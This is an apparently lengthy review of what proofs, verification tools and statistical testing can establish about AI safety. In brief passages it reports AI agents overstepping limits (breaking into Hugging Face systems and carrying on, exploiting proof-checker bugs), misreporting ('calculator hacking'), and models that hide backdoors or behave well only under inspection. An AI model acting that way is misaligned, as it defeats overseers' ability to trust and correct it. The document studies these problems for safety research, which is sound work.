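A certificate for one version of a model doesn't cover the next version. This matters most for a system that modifies its own code, the subject of the second half of Gumbau Mezquita's preprint. He represents self-modification by a rule Φ that takes the code of one version and returns the code of the next. He proves that if Φ sometimes destroys a property, and a few technical conditions hold, no algorithm can tell for every program whether Φ changes the program's status, meaning whether the program has the property. Rice's theorem applies because the answer depends only on the function that the program computes.

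His stronger conclusion doesn't follow. He claims that even if the current version is known to have the property, no algorithm can decide whether the next version will, so only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing could have a lasting certificate. In the preprint's own example, the property is that the program gives an answer for every input, and Φ produces a new version that answers only the input 0 and runs for ever on anything else. If the current version has the property, the next version certainly lacks it, so an algorithm that always predicts that the property will be lost is right every time.

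For other rules the conclusion is true. Suppose the current version's answer to the input 0 is the code of some program e. On input y, the new version runs e for y steps. If e has halted by then, the new version never answers. Otherwise, it gives the current version's answer to y. The new version answers every input if and only if e never halts, so predicting whether the property survives is as hard as the halting problem. Whether anyone can certify the next version therefore depends on what changes the system may make. Developers could, for example, allow only changes that come with a proof that the property survives.

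That possibility also weakens his argument about supervision. He claims that a supervisor of a general AI system must be at least as expressive as the system, so the supervisor is just as hard to certify, and so on without end. But if the system has to supply proofs, the supervisor only needs to check them. A fixed program can easily check a proof line by line, even when the proof is about something much more complicated than the program.

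### Proof by invariant

A finite proof can cover infinitely many runs without checking each one. The usual way is to find an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout every run. Suppose an AI agent can spend money only by sending requests to a piece of payment software. The software records the amount spent, which starts at 0 pounds, and the amount remaining, which starts at 100 pounds. It rejects any request for a negative amount or for more than the amount remaining. Otherwise it pays, adding the payment to the amount spent and subtracting it from the amount remaining. The claim to be proved is that the agent never spends more than 100 pounds.

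The invariant is that the two numbers add up to 100 and the remaining amount isn't negative. The proof has three parts, which are the ones that Kang and Kim list for invariants in general:

- The invariant is true at the start, because 0 + 100 = 100.
- No step makes it false. A refused request changes nothing, and a payment moves the same amount from one number to the other without taking the remainder below 0.
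- The invariant excludes a violation. If the remainder isn't negative and the sum is 100, the amount spent is at most 100.

The claim is therefore true for every sequence of requests, of any length, from any model. Like the proof about the password filter, this proof is about the software around the model. Nobody has found a similarly simple condition that explains why a large language model would never do a particular harmful thing.

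Like an exploit, a proof of safety is a finite object that anyone can check, but there is no rule for when to stop looking for one. The search cannot succeed if the program is unsafe. It can also fail if the program is safe, because of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Let T be the theory in which the proofs are written, and consider a program that goes through all possible proofs in T and prints the password if it finds a proof of a contradiction. If T is consistent, there is no such proof and the program is safe. But T cannot prove that the program is safe, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible for any consistent theory with enough arithmetic.

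So a given theory cannot prove every true safety statement. A stronger theory can prove the one in this example, but there are other true safety statements that the stronger theory cannot prove. The example also depends on an endless search. If the password model never leaks on D, even a very weak theory of arithmetic can prove it, because the proof can consist of the full calculation for every prompt in D. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't make the password claim unprovable, but every proof may be too long for anyone to write.

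### What a safety proof rests on

Suppose the developers do have a proof, and a computer has checked it. Kang and Kim argue that this guarantees the safety of the deployed system only on four conditions:

- The proof checker is sound, so it accepts nothing but genuine proofs.
- The theory is consistent.
- The mathematical definitions capture what people mean by safety.
- The mathematical description of the system matches the system that people actually use.

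Proof checkers are programs and can have bugs. Lean, a checker many mathematicians use, needed several corrections in 2026 to the part that decides whether a proof is valid. An OpenAI agent had used one of the bugs to produce two different "proofs" of a contradiction. Users can guard against such bugs by running a second, independently written checker.

The theory only needs to be consistent for its safety proofs to be correct, because a safety statement says that no input makes the program leak. Suppose the theory proved a program safe when some input made it leak. Running the program on that input is a finite calculation, which the theory can reproduce, so the theory would also prove that the program leaks and would be inconsistent. By Gödel's theorem, the theory can't prove its own consistency, so something must still be taken on trust. But all the theory's proofs share this one assumption,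 which mathematicians have examined for a century, whereas without proofs each new program would need its own assumption.

The other two conditions are not mathematical questions. As the filter example showed, a proof that the exact password never appears does not rule out the password spelt backwards. And a proof about a filter on the model's answers is no use if the deployed system also shows users error messages that bypass the filter. Kang and Kim classify the failure of an OpenAI sandbox in July 2026 as this second kind of failure, because testers had treated a component as a channel for fetching software when it could also send requests elsewhere. A sandbox watches a program and blocks forbidden steps, so the question becomes whether every way out passes through the sandbox, rather than whether the program is safe.

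*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2018) proves a limit on how far a machine can vouch for itself. Alexander treats a machine as a program that prints an endless list of statements, and he says that it "knows" whatever is on the list. The list contains basic arithmetic and logic, includes whatever follows from its contents, and contains nothing false. Such a machine can know that everything it knows is true, or it can know its own code, but it can't know both.

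The proof uses a sentence G that means "G is not on the list printed by the program with this code", where the code is the machine's own. If G were on the list, it would be false, but the list contains nothing false. So G is not on the list and is therefore true. A machine that knew its own code and knew that all its knowledge was true could follow the same reasoning. G would then appear on its list, which would make G false.

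Alexander credits the impossibility to William Reinhardt and proves that a machine can have either kind of self-knowledge alone. He says the paper isn't about artificial intelligence, and real systems don't print every consequence of what they accept. The limit also applies only to what the machine can know about itself. An outsider can know both its code and that its list contains nothing false. So if an AI system verifies other systems, the result is a reason for someone else to establish that the verifier can be trusted.

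### What it costs to check a network

Properties of a finite network are decidable, so the next question is how long deciding them takes. Much of the research concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems.

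One can see the difficulty by turning a well-known NP-complete puzzle into a network. The puzzle has a number of variables, each of which is 0 for "no" or 1 for "yes", and a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". Is there a choice of values that meets every condition? The network takes the variables as inputs, each between 0 and 1, and adds up two kinds of term:

- For the condition "a or b or not c" it computes ReLU(c − a − b). This is 1 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, the only choice of values that breaks the condition, and 0 for every other.
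- For each variable a it computes a − ReLU(2a − 1). This is 0 if a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so fractions add to the total.

No term is ever negative, so the output is 0 exactly when the inputs are a solution. The claim "the output is above 0 for all inputs between 0 and 1" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that quickly settled every claim of this kind would also quickly solve all such puzzles.

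If we know which ReLUs are active on an input that causes a violation, we can easily confirm that a violation exists. The network is then a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find such an input. No equally short way is known to confirm that a network has no violation. That problem is coNP-complete.

Language models are mostly transformers, networks in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions through attention. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind in which each position draws on exactly one other, and its results also hold for transformers that use fixed-precision arithmetic. The transformer reads a text and accepts or rejects it. If "accept" means that something forbidden happens, the safety claim is that the transformer accepts no text of any length.

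They prove that deciding this is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory exponential in the problem's size. The question is still decidable for texts of unlimited length, because every such transformer is equivalent to a much larger finite-state machine. But they expect any general method to need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

Transformers are so hard to check because a small one can enforce rules on an enormous text. In an example from the paper, a program equivalent to a transformer accepts only texts that number their positions from 0000 to 1111 in order, with a letter after each number and limits on which letters may follow one another. This 4-bit counter gives 16 positions, and an N-bit counter gives 2^N. With a refinement of this idea, a transformer can check a record of a long computation. The shortest text it accepts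 can then be doubly exponential in length, so even a single exploit might be too long to write down.

The password model is easier to check because D contains only prompts of 1,000 tokens. Any prompt that causes a leak is therefore short, and one run confirms the leak, so the search for a leak is in NP. Even so, no known method is fast in every case.

All these results describe the worst case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* acknowledges that they don't imply every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify. A particular trained network may be much easier to check than the one built from the puzzle, and verification tools rely on this.

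### Sound bounds and how tools tighten them

Verification tools avoid trying inputs one at a time. They calculate limits that the output can't exceed for any input in a given range. A tiny network shows how this works and why it can fail:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

The simplest method tracks the smallest and largest value of each part. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. So y is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

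These bounds are correct but too wide. For x up to 1, the second ReLU is 0 and y equals x. For x from 1 to 2, y = x − (x − 1) = 1, so the true range is 0 to 1. The simple method combined the largest value of ReLU(x), which occurs at x = 2, with the smallest value of ReLU(x − 1), which doesn't occur there.

A tool can recover the true range by splitting the inputs at x = 1, where the second ReLU switches on. Within each half, every ReLU is either always active or always inactive, so the network is a linear formula. The tool has to compute the range from that formula. If it again tracked only the smallest and largest values, it would get 0 to 2 for the upper half, because it would treat x and x − 1 as unrelated.

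| Claim, for x from 0 to 2 | True? | Simple bounds | After splitting at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y is never above 3 | Yes | Proved | Proved |
| y is never above 1.5 | Yes | Undecided | Proved |
| y is never above 0.5 | No | Undecided | Refuted, for example by x = 1 |

The simple method is sound because it never proves a false claim, but it is incomplete because it fails to prove the true claim about 1.5. An "undecided" result is therefore no evidence against the network. Splitting makes the method complete for ReLU networks, since their units have only finitely many combinations of active and inactive states. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90, so tools split only where their bounds are too wide to settle the claim.

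A tool can reduce the need for splitting by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of a smallest and a largest number. Here x runs from 0 to 2, so ReLU(x) is x, and y is x − ReLU(x − 1). Over this range, ReLU(x − 1) is never below the line x − 1, so y is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. It is also never above the line x/2, so y is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. These lines give the exact range of y, 0 to 1, without any splitting. If the tool had used the horizontal line at 0 as its lower bound for ReLU(x − 1), it would have found only that y is at most 2. Good tools therefore adjust the lines to make the final bound as tight as they can.

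### The state of the tools

The researchers who build these tools compare them in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew during the evaluation. The competition used 16 regular sets of problems and 9 additional ones. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In a typical problem, the network classifies handwritten digits, and the property is local robustness on one image.

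α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN runs on graphics processors and combines adjustable straight-line bounds with splitting. NeuralSAT also records each dead end so as not to repeat it, a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles. Other teams enclose the possible outputs of each layer in a geometric shape and follow the shape through the network.

A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing if it ran out of time. It lost 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing was a poor strategy. The organisers usually didn't know the right answers in advance. If two tools gave different answers, the one that reported a violation had to produce an input that caused it. Running the model once on that input settled the dispute, but a faulty proof could go unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample.

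The networks vary greatly in size. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. VGG-16, an image classifier, has about 138 million parameters. Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a problem is, because when a property allows only very small changes to one image, most of the ReLUs are in a known state. None of the problem sets the teams name involves a large language model.

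Each set of problems had a total time limit of six hours, enough for example for six problems of an hour each or a hundred of 3.6 minutes each. The available computers had at most one graphics processor. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem after years of significant effort.

NNV's developers added a statistical method that copes better with large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Rounding can also undermine a proof. The proof may treat the network's numbers as exact, while the computer that runs the network rounds them, so the running network could violate a property that was proved. PyRAT's developers say that their bounds allow for rounding. Accounting for rounding is a small part of meeting Kang and Kim's condition that the mathematical description must match the deployed system.

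These tools can prove safety claims about every input in a region, which no amount of sampling can do. But the region must have a mathematical description, such as "every image within this distance of that one." There is no such description for "every prompt that asks for help with a weapon," so a tool would have nothing to verify even if it could handle a model of that size.

### Claims that go too far

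Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that five independent proofs show that safe and highly capable AI is impossible. The paper is a preprint, and Yao was still working on a formal check of its main theorems in Lean. Its complexity result is sound but does not support Yao's conclusion, and several of the other arguments fail.

The complexity result is that checking a model's safety is coNP-complete, even if people tolerate a small share of unsafe inputs. The proof encodes a logical formula in the model, as in the puzzle above. For inputs of m bits, it covers only tolerances below 2^−m, the share that a single unsafe input represents. This range shrinks as m grows, so Yao is wrong that the tolerance required in aviation or medicine, about 10^−9, falls within it for any sufficiently complex system. From m = 30 onwards, 10^−9 lies outside the range. For m up to 29, the proof does cover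 10^−9, but such a model has at most about 540 million possible inputs, and a computer could try them all.

Yao also claims that the safe settings of a network's parameters have a total volume of zero, so that training would never find one, but a step in the proof contradicts this. Yao argues that if a network has more than the required safety margin, an arbitrarily small change to its parameters can bring the margin below the requirement. This can't be true if the margin changes continuously with the parameters, as Yao also states. If the requirement is 0.01 and the network has a margin of 0.03, all sufficiently small changes leave the margin above 0.01. The network is then surrounded by other safe ones, and together they have a positive volume. Yao's experiment is also evidence against the claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple models, 186 (0.372%) met the safety threshold, but the expected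 number would be zero if safe models had zero volume.

Another calculation gives the share of safe models as 1 in 2^(2^m). It assumes that exactly one possible behaviour is safe, but many can be. For example, any behaviour keeps a password secret if the model's answers never contain it.

The argument that Yao considers central is informal. People use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules they want a system to follow. To teach it those rules safely, they would need examples that cover every case, and Yao says that producing these would require the complete list of rules. But people can label examples correctly without being able to state a rule, as they do when they recognise cats in photographs. A finite set of examples does leave other cases open, which is a serious problem for safety but not a logical contradiction.

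Yao argues that a model could contain a trap that no alignment method could remove and no verifier could find. A secret key determines which inputs cause a catastrophe, and without the key those inputs look random. However, the trap goes off on about half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing it. A flaw has to be confined to rare inputs to stay hidden from tests. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant such a flaw so that no efficient test will find it.

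## What a finite set of tests can establish

Whether testing finds a flaw depends on how rare the flaw is and how many tests the developers run. Suppose they run n tests and the model passes them all. What can they conclude about its failure rate p, the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen use?

### The bound after n clean tests

If testers draw each test independently from the conditions in which people will use the model, and recognise every failure, a model that fails with probability p per use will pass all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. For example, a model that fails once in 1,000 uses passes 3,000 tests in a row with probability 0.999^3000, or about 5%.

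The bound is the failure rate at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true rate were above 3/n, the tests would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Other confidence levels change only the 3, which becomes 4.6 for 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the general formula for small medical trials in which nobody suffers a side effect.

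| Clean tests | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.000003 | 30 |
| 3 billion | 0.000000001 | 0.01 |

At one test a second, 3 billion tests would take about 95 years.

The 95% describes how well the tests catch bad models, not the probability that a model which passed is good. If a laboratory tested only models with failure rates above 3/n, a few would pass by luck, and the conclusion would be wrong for every model that passed.

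The bound is also an average over all uses. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule can be applied to subgroups such as age groups. If only 200 of 10,000 clean tests were in Welsh, the bound for Welsh speakers is 3/200, or 1.5%, fifty times the overall bound.

Both assumptions can fail without anyone noticing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If an automated grader misses half of a model's failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. Tests may also depend on one another. If testers make 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 templates, and the model's success depends only on the template, they have run only 100 independent tests and the bound is 3%.

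### Attackers, new uses and new versions

An attacker searches for prompts that cause failures rather than drawing them at random, so randomly drawn tests no longer represent the conditions of use. Random tests will almost certainly miss a single leaking prompt, but an attacker who finds it will succeed every time, as will anyone they share it with.

Attackers may not need a clever prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small language models. With randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they switched it on and sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. They also estimated that another model, Phi-4, would answer one of the requests harmfully about once in a million attempts, but 19%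 of the time after an ordinary paraphrase.

The conditions of use can also change without any attacker, which researchers call distribution shift. If no kind of input becomes more than ten times as common as in testing, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, so a bound of 0.0003 weakens to 0.003. But if people start using the model in a way the tests never covered, such as with a new tool, no multiplier will correct the bound.

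Once developers update the model, the bound applies only to the old version. They can test the new version, but they need fresh tests if they adjusted the model until it passed the old ones.

### A low failure rate is not a universal claim

Suppose testers draw 10,000 of the 10^5000 prompts in D at random, and none of them leaks the password. They can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.03% of the prompts in D leak. That still allows almost 3 × 10^4996 leaking prompts, whereas the universal claim is that there are none. Since nearly all of D is gibberish, the test also provides very little evidence about prompts that people would write.

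Kang and Kim call a statement "assured" only if a proof of it is available, so assurance in their sense has no degrees, and no number of clean tests can provide it. That is the right standard for a universal claim. But a developer worried about rude answers may only need a low failure rate, which tests can establish. A bound that allows 3,000 failures in 10 million uses is of little help if a failure could kill many people.

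### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal tries to turn the limits of testing into a general limit on verification. To soundness and completeness she adds tractability, which means that the verifier's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of parameters. She argues that no verifier can have all three properties, although each pair is possible:

- Sound and complete: an exact solver, which may take exponentially long.
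- Sound and tractable: a tool that computes quick bounds, which leaves some aligned models uncertified.
- Complete and tractable: a program that always prints "aligned", which never rejects an aligned model.

Her first theorem relies on NP-completeness and Rice's theorem, while her second is about evidence. A tractable verifier can make only finitely many queries, and two models can agree on all of those but differ on other inputs.

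She illustrates this with a classifier that takes a number x from 0 to 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The classifier counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 isn't, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06.

Suppose the verifier queries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Both classifiers output 1 every time, as does every classifier with a threshold below 0.1. Some of these classifiers are misaligned, so a sound verifier must reject them all, including the aligned ones.

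The general bound comes from counting gaps. The n queries divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, so at least one gap has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. Suppose that the boundary between aligned and misaligned thresholds lies in the middle of that gap. All classifiers with thresholds in the gap give the same answers to the queries, so a sound verifier must reject the aligned half, which has a width of at least

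1/(2(n + 1))

For nine queries this is 1/20, or 0.05. In Agarwal's example, that is the whole range of aligned thresholds.

### What a verifier can do besides query

The bound depends on where the boundary lies relative to the queries. In the example, the verifier knows that the boundary is 0.05, so it can query that input. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the classifier is aligned. If the output is 0, θ is at least 0.05, and the classifier is misaligned unless θ is exactly 0.05. This single query therefore certifies every aligned classifier except the one with θ = 0.05.

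Agarwal states the bound for any deterministic verifier, but her proof assumes that the verifier chooses all its queries in advance. A verifier can instead start at 0.5 and use each answer to halve the range in which θ might lie. After nine queries, that range is 1/512 wide, or about 0.002. Wherever the boundary lies, the verifier then rejects aligned thresholds across a width of at most 0.002, which contradicts the claimed minimum of 0.05.

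The most serious objection is that the proof of the second theorem wrongly assumes that two models with the same answers must get the same verdict. This is true only of a verifier that sees nothing except the answers, but Agarwal defines a verifier as taking the model itself as input. Since θ is the model's only parameter, a white-box verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05. This verifier is sound, complete and very fast, and it makes no queries.

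Her experiment also uses a verifier that reads the parameters. She trained a small network to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, then used simple interval bounds to check larger and larger parts of it. The method certified parts covering up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. Each certificate covers infinitely many inputs without querying the network, so the experiment doesn't illustrate the limits of finite evidence. The inconclusive results may be due to loose bounds, which splitting the region could tighten. The network may also violate the property somewhere, since it reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, in which case a sound verifier should not certify the whole region.

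Unless black-box testers know something about the model beyond its answers, no finite set of answers can rule out a failure on an input they haven't tried.

With white-box access to a large network, the difficulty is computational. The parameters determine the answer, but nobody can read it off them as one can read θ, and computing it may take too long. If NP-complete problems have no fast solution, the trilemma holds for ReLU networks, but only the first theorem then supports it. Agarwal claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if those problems had fast solutions. This is wrong for white-box verifiers, because they could use a fast solution to check simple universal claims about such networks directly from the parameters.

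Testers can also accept a small risk of error instead of requiring strict soundness. If 59 randomly chosen inputs all get the output 1, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the classifier is aligned, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. This method isn't complete, although Agarwal classes such statistical methods as complete. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned but passes all 59 tests only about 9% of the time.

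### Measuring rare failures with fewer tests

Random testing takes many runs when failures are rare. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes around 10 million runs. Testers can reduce this number through importance sampling, which means oversampling inputs where failures are likely and then weighting the results to correct for it. If one kind of question makes up 1% of use but 50% of the tests, each failure on such a question counts as 0.01/0.5, or 1/50, of a failure.

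Kim and colleagues tested models on school mathematics problems, using nine templates with about 100,000 combinations of names and numbers each. They found that failures cluster around particular values. On a problem about coloured balls, 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Their algorithm starts with random samples, then repeatedly shifts towards the values that cause failures. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to reach the same precision.

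Until the algorithm finds some failures, it can't learn where to look for more and continues to sample at random. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure, so the savings they report don't apply to a model that has passed every test.

Angell and colleagues avoid this problem by altering a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version. They sample that version's answers and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt. The method requires the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. They checked their estimates against 10,000 samples per prompt from the original model, which is too few to confirm the smallest probabilities they report, such as 5 in a trillion.

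*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of rare behavior using only a model's answers. The method breaks a rare event into steps and, at each step, continues the search from the prompts that got furthest. For example, if one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and one in ten of those an extremely long one, then the probability of an extremely long answer is 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the paper estimates the probability of excessively long answers in twelve models, and of repetitive answers in ten of them.

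However, these probabilities apply to artificial prompts, which the method creates by picking random points in a mathematical space and converting them into the nearest tokens of a second model. Eshra and colleagues found that the probabilities vary substantially with the choice of second model, and warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

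In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures among many queries from a small evaluation in which none occurred. When a model's answers vary at random, even a query that has always produced a refusal has some probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise as the set grows, and they extrapolate this trend to larger sets.

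Suppose the riskiest query in a typical set of 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the riskiest in a set of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10^−2, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a probability of 10^−1. To fit the trend, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives reasons to expect such a line under fairly general conditions, though not in every case.

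In one study, researchers generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a query produces the targeted output) among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. On average, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

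Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation and that users don't adapt their queries to the model's answers. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation, whereas popular models receive billions of queries a day. The method also requires risk to rise gradually from one query to the next. If a model leaks its password only in response to one exact phrase, other prompts may show no trend pointing to that phrase.

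### Predictions compared with actual use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested safety forecasts against what happened after release. They cut off past ChatGPT conversations after a user message and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Real conversations contain few signs of a test, which helps if models behave differently when they detect one.

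The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, and expect better engineering to reduce them.

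On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But across several releases, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Williams and colleagues revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results.

Williams and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 replies from the released model and found none. The 3/n rule would give a bound of about 0.0004%, but it applies only if testers recognise a failure the first time they see it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new kind only after ten occurrences, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This raises the bound to about 20/n, or 0.00286%.

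A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to look for such failures, but this will not help if the failure depends on a new ability that nothing in the old conversations would lead the model to use.

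## Why good behaviour may not show that a model is aligned

A model can pass every test and still have a failure that appears only under conditions that have not arisen yet. Alignment is therefore harder to establish than robustness. To check robustness, testers can list the changes the model should withstand and try some of them, but alignment also depends on what the model would pursue in situations nobody has thought to specify.

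People attribute a goal to a model to predict its choices in new situations. This need not imply that the model has feelings or an inner life. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) takes this view, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A bear, for example, hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and describing it this way helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes. But the goal people attribute to a model can fit everything it has done so far and still lead them to predict wrongly.

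### Two goals that pass the same tests

Suppose the password model has one of these goals:

- Do what the developers intend.
- Do what whoever controls the servers wants.

During testing the developers control the servers, so both goals lead to the same answer on every prompt. If a thief then copies the model to another machine and asks for the password, a model with the first goal refuses and a model with the second complies. The testers could have told these two goals apart by staging a theft, if the model had believed it was real. But other pairs of goals differ only in situations that the testers didn't stage.

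Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, a preprint by a single author, gives an example with a simulated robot that has to cross a grid containing deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. After release, only half the layouts have guardrails. Three different robots can pass every test:

- One avoids lava whether or not there are guardrails.
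- One finds its way by the guardrails and blunders into the lava when they are missing.
- One also aims to take as few steps as possible. It keeps to the safe path where it detects guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut.

The robot that blunders lacks robustness, while the robot that takes shortcuts has a different goal. The tests can't distinguish either from the safe robot, and an observer who later sees a robot in the lava may not be able to tell which fault caused this.

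Harm is therefore ambiguous evidence too. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. A model's written reasoning sometimes helps distinguish accidents from misalignment. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they recognised that the attack was unintended but carried on. The evaluation organisation METR called it a misalignment incident.

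### Arvan's argument

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that no safety research can solve this problem. A model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and lie after that. Its behaviour before that date would fit both rules. Any finite set of observations fits infinitely many goals, some aligned and some not, so Arvan concludes that researchers can't know which one their model has until it misbehaves. He says the same of research on a model's inner workings, because it too covers only a tiny share of the situations the model could face.

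The argument resembles a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions predict different colours for emeralds first examined afterwards. Arvan's date has now passed, but the problem remains because a sceptic can always choose a later one.

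Arvan is right that finite evidence never excludes every rival rule, but this is also true of evidence about bridges and friends. Every safe crossing so far fits both "this bridge carries lorries" and "this bridge carries lorries until next Tuesday". Thirty years of honesty from a friend also fit the possibility that the friend will start lying next week. If this ruled out knowledge, nobody could know that a bridge is sound or a friend honest. On the usual view, people can know such things without excluding every conceivable alternative.

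The number of rivals also doesn't make any of them likely. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges compares some arguments about AI with those of creationists, who count the possible forms of a protein, estimate that hardly any would work, and conclude that nobody could find a working one at random. Training doesn't pick goals at random, just as evolution doesn't pick proteins at random. Infinitely many rivals can also share a total probability of 1%, for instance if the first has 0.5%, the next 0.25%, and so on. To show that misaligned goals are likely, Arvan would need evidence about what training tends to produce.

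His example has a further weakness. A network with fixed parameters has no clock and can only go by the dates in its input, so testers can give it a later date. This test isn't conclusive, because the model might respond differently to a fake date than to a real one, but it turns a claim about the future into a claim about prompts, some of which testers can run today. He also goes too far in extending his argument to the model's inner workings. If two models of the same design would answer some prompt differently, their parameters must differ somewhere. Perhaps no one can find or understand that difference, but the evidence exists before the model misbehaves.

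### Why a model is not quite like a bridge

The comparison with bridges is limited because a capable model, unlike a bridge, may be able to tell an inspection from ordinary use. If the model has a goal that its developers would remove, behaving well during inspections serves that goal. Arvan also makes this point, which is stronger than his argument from infinitely many rivals because it needs only one credible rival.

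An example with invented numbers shows what testing can do about this problem. Suppose the developers initially think there is a 90% chance that their model is aligned, a 9% chance that it has an ordinary fault that appears in 1% of tests, and a 1% chance that it is misaligned but behaves well in every test. The model then passes 1,000 tests.

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | Probability after |
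|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90% | 100% | 98.9% |
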